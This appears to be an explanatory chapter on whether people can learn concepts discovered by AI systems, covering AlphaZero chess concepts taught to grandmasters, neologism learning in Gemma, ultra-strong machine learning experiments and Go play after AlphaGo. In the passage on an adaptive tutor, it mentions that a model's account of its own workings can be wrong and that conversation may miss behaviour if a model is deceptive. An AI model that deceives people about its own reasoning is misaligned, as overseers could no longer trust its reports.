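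## Teaching people the concepts that machines have learned

If a network has a useful concept that people lack, the most direct way to find out whether people can grasp it is to try to teach it. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero's chess concepts, in the study that used two circles to picture what humans and machines represent. Chess suits this because centuries of books and games record what people know about it, and strong programs can evaluate moves.

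### How the researchers found candidate concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program that tries possible continuations and picks the most promising one. Schut and colleagues assumed that the choice often has a reason, and that the reason corresponds to a direction in the network's activations.

To find such a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of the rejected one. The method looks for a list of weights $v$ that solves

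$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every } t\le T$$

The quantity $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small makes the vector sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. A vector of all zeros would meet the condition as written, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin.

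For example, a layer might have three activations. After one move, they are (3, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 2) in the rejected one. After two moves, they are (2, 4, 1) and (1, 4.5, 1). If the margin is 1, the smallest solution is $v=(1,0,0)$, which scores the chosen line 3 and the rejected line 1 after one move, then 2 and 1 after two moves. The first activation alone separates the two lines, so it is the candidate concept.

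The real layers are much larger, so many vectors could separate two lines by accident. The researchers reduced this risk by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the game. They also used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, because they wanted concepts learned late in training.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered, a number called the rank. At layer 19, the rank was about 5% higher for AlphaZero's games (8,269) than for the human ones (7,857). The ranks of the raw board positions were nearly equal (728 and 730), so the extra directions did not simply come from more varied positions. This only hints that AlphaZero has additional concepts, because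 the rank includes meaningless directions as well as meaningful ones.

### Two filters

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

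The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the $k$ main directions in the activations for human games, and then from the $k$ main directions for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it with less error for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

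A concept can pass the novelty filter even if people already know it, as long as it is rare in their games. The grandmasters' reactions are therefore also useful evidence.

### Four grandmasters

All four participants had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

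| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra puzzles | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 | 6 points |

The last row is slightly inconsistent. Going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of 9 points, but the reported gain is 6, which would match a final score of 7 of 16.

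All four improved, but by only eleven puzzles in total. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With four puzzles per concept, one unusually hard puzzle could explain a fall. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking as a possible cause.

The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, for a net gain of eleven puzzles. Results that vary this much must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain might still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

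A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had learned to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. The researchers could have tested it by showing other grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student program. A puzzle counted as solved only if the answer matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero, not whether they won more games.

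Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first reported the study in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The version published in 2025 describes the result as a proof of concept and calls for a larger study.

### What one of the concepts looks like

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost.

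Chess players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. AlphaZero combined the two in a way that goes against the usual advice not to trade a queen for weaker pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and called a plan in another puzzle for the concept "not natural". Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so the grandmaster may have learned to use a concept that nobody can yet define.

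*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess network. It detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. This fits the decision to look for new concepts late in AlphaZero's network. But the lower accuracy could also mean that the deeper layers store familiar concepts in a form that is harder to read.

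### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone. If they had had a word for each concept, they could have asked questions about it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines need new words, or neologisms, to talk about concepts they don't share. They say a description in ordinary English, even if long enough to capture a concept, is too clumsy to use repeatedly, just as it would be tedious to describe a house every time we mention one. A single word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat".

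Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to add such words to a small version of Google's Gemma:

1. They added a word to the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers, called an embedding. They started it off as a copy of a neutral word, such as "accurate".
2. They wrote training examples in which a question ended with a request for an answer of the new kind, followed by an answer that showed the concept, such as a single sentence.
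3. They adjusted only the new word's embedding until the request made such answers more likely. The rest of the model stayed fixed.
4. They asked the model what the word meant.
5. They replaced the new word in the request with the model's description, to see whether the description had the same effect.

The scores measure how far the model's answers moved from its normal answers toward the training examples, as a percentage of the gap between the two. For example, normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% means an average of about two sentences.

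| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Gemma had never trained on descriptions of these words, yet its own descriptions of them often worked about as well as the words themselves. The exception was frequent use of "like". Gemma could do this on request, but it could not describe the style well enough to reproduce it.

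A description can also produce the right behaviour without being a good definition. For wrong answers, another model summarized Gemma's replies into a description that suggested responding with a random word or a string of characters. Following this description produces wrong answers, but the training examples were not random strings.

### "Give me a lack answer"

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". They thought this had little to do with brevity, but when they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a lack recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The word also shortened the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

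The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Another example is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering. These words are evidence that a model can give a word a meaning that people would not expect. They are weaker evidence of concepts that people don't have, because everyone understands brevity and flattery. The researchers also give only their own impression that "lack" means something different to people, and some people might guess that a "lack" answer leaves things out.

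People chose nearly all the concepts in these experiments, so the results mainly show that people can teach words to a model. One experiment came closer to a machine's own concept by using a new word for answers that Gemini rated more probable than a reference answer. The smaller model gave such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when it was given five examples. Nobody has shown that a person can learn what makes those answers more probable.

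A follow-up study suggests that a new word adds little if ordinary language already covers the concept. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught the open model Mistral 7B one new word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. For short answers, the new word and a plain English instruction worked equally well. For child-friendly answers, the instruction closed 86% of the gap and the new word closed 69%.

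When asked about the child-friendly word, the model sometimes made up words, such as "poornessily", which it said meant making things simple for everyone. The researchers suspect that the model was trying to write the child-friendly word but had hardly ever seen it in an answer, which is a more mundane explanation than the start of a machine language.

### Do people perform better afterwards?

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning, each stricter than the last. A weak system improves with data. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in a form that people can read. Meta-DENDRAL did this by learning rules for interpreting chemical measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes it as one of the first important machine-learning systems. An ultra-strong system must also teach people something that improves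 their own performance.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express this as a difference between two groups:

$$E_{ex}=\tau_{ex}-\tau_h$$

Here $\tau_h$ is the average score on new problems for people who studied only examples, and $\tau_{ex}$ is the average for people who also had the machine's explanations. The system is ultra-strong only if $\tau_{ex} - \tau_h$ is reliably above zero. The AlphaZero study can't show this because it had only one group.

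Ai and colleagues tried to teach people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. If any of eight parts could be faulty, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven yields only about 0.54 bits.

A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models turned the rules into plain English. The researchers analysed the results of 144 people. Forty learned from practice with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks.

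The experts' explanations seemed to help the 56 people who had done well on the first problem. On circuits, these people clearly outperformed similar people in the other two groups. But this analysis was exploratory, and the explanations did not help everyone. The pattern also differs from the expertise reversal effect, in which extra guidance mostly helps beginners. Perhaps people who did worse on the first problem needed a different explanation, not just a shorter one.

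Other language models had rated the machine-written explanations highly. They even rated texts from this system above hand-written ones from two earlier studies, although the hand-written texts had successfully taught people a game strategy and a sorting method. Ai and colleagues blame the length and complexity of the machine-written texts, which were long and well organized, whereas the experts stated the main rule briefly. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may write explanations that teach better, but high ratings from another model would not be good evidence of that.

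A hospital could use the same design if its heart network relied on an unfamiliar combination of measurements. Two groups of cardiologists would study the same patients, and one group would also get an explanation of the combination. Both groups would then estimate the risk for new patients. The hospital would do best to score these estimates against which patients later became ill, because cardiologists who had only learned to imitate the network would also copy its mistakes.

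### A tutor that adapts to its learner

The participants in both studies received fixed lessons. Kim and colleagues instead want a model to explain itself as a good teacher would, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model has to keep track of what the learner knows and take the initiative, not just answer questions. The learner should end up with a better understanding of the model.

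They imagine, for example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It introduces a new concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, and answers questions about them. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why their plans fail.

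This proposal has not been tested, and it would be hard to evaluate because each learner's replies change the model's next response, so no two people get the same lesson. Researchers could still compare the final scores of people who had the tutor with those of people who didn't. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary at the end so that others can check the lesson's content.

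The tutor's account of its own play might also be wrong, as Claude's account of how it added numbers was. Kim and colleagues warn that conversation can miss important behaviour, particularly if a model is deceptive, and recommend examining the network directly when a lot is at stake. A chess player can test the tutor's advice in a game, which a patient can't easily do with advice about his heart.

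### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from machines for years, without a special curriculum. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues found that people's play improved after AlphaGo as they moved away from traditional strategies. Other studies found that players came up with more new moves but also converged on fewer patterns.

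*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measures their tension, meaning how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. Tension is high when one move can affect many groups of stones at once. To measure it, the researchers used a Go program to estimate who would end up owning each area, then checked which estimates changed together when they added a stone at random.

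Tension was roughly level until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed higher than before. Professional Go players now leave more conflicts open at the same time, as strong programs do. On average, they play slightly closer to the previous move than they used to, while the programs in computer tournaments play farther away, so they have not simply copied where those programs put their stones.

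But the rise in tension began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that earlier Go programs were improving around that time, but other changes in training or competition could also have contributed. Higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games. The study shows that professional play has become more like machine play in this respect, but it doesn't show that players understand the reasons for the programs' moves.

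It is also unusually easy to learn from a machine in Go. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) lists three conditions for a machine's strategy to spread among people. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, able to learn it and pass it on, and able to see that it works better. The third condition is easier to meet in Go, where a player sees the result within hours, than in cardiology, where a doctor who adopted a new way of combining measurements might wait ten years to find out whether it predicted heart attacks.

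### New ideas and ungraspable ones

Mathematical proofs help to distinguish ideas that are merely new from ideas that people can't grasp. In 1996, EQP, a program written by William McCune, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. The proof was short and people could check each step, but its formulas were so deeply nested that checking them gave little sense of why the conjecture was true. The mathematician Louis Kauffman later made the argument easier to follow by replacing the nested formulas with drawings of boxes. The idea had been unfamiliar and badly presented, but people could learn it.

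A proof from 2016 is harder to learn from. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, there are always three numbers of the same colour for which $a^2+b^2=c^2$. The full proof took up about 200 terabytes. It uses no strange concepts, and a person could check any single step, but nobody could read all of it in a lifetime.

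Nobody knows whether a short proof of that result exists. If one does, people may eventually understand why the result is true, not just that it is. A network that depended on millions of separate exceptions would be hard to understand for the same reason, because it would contain no general idea to learn.
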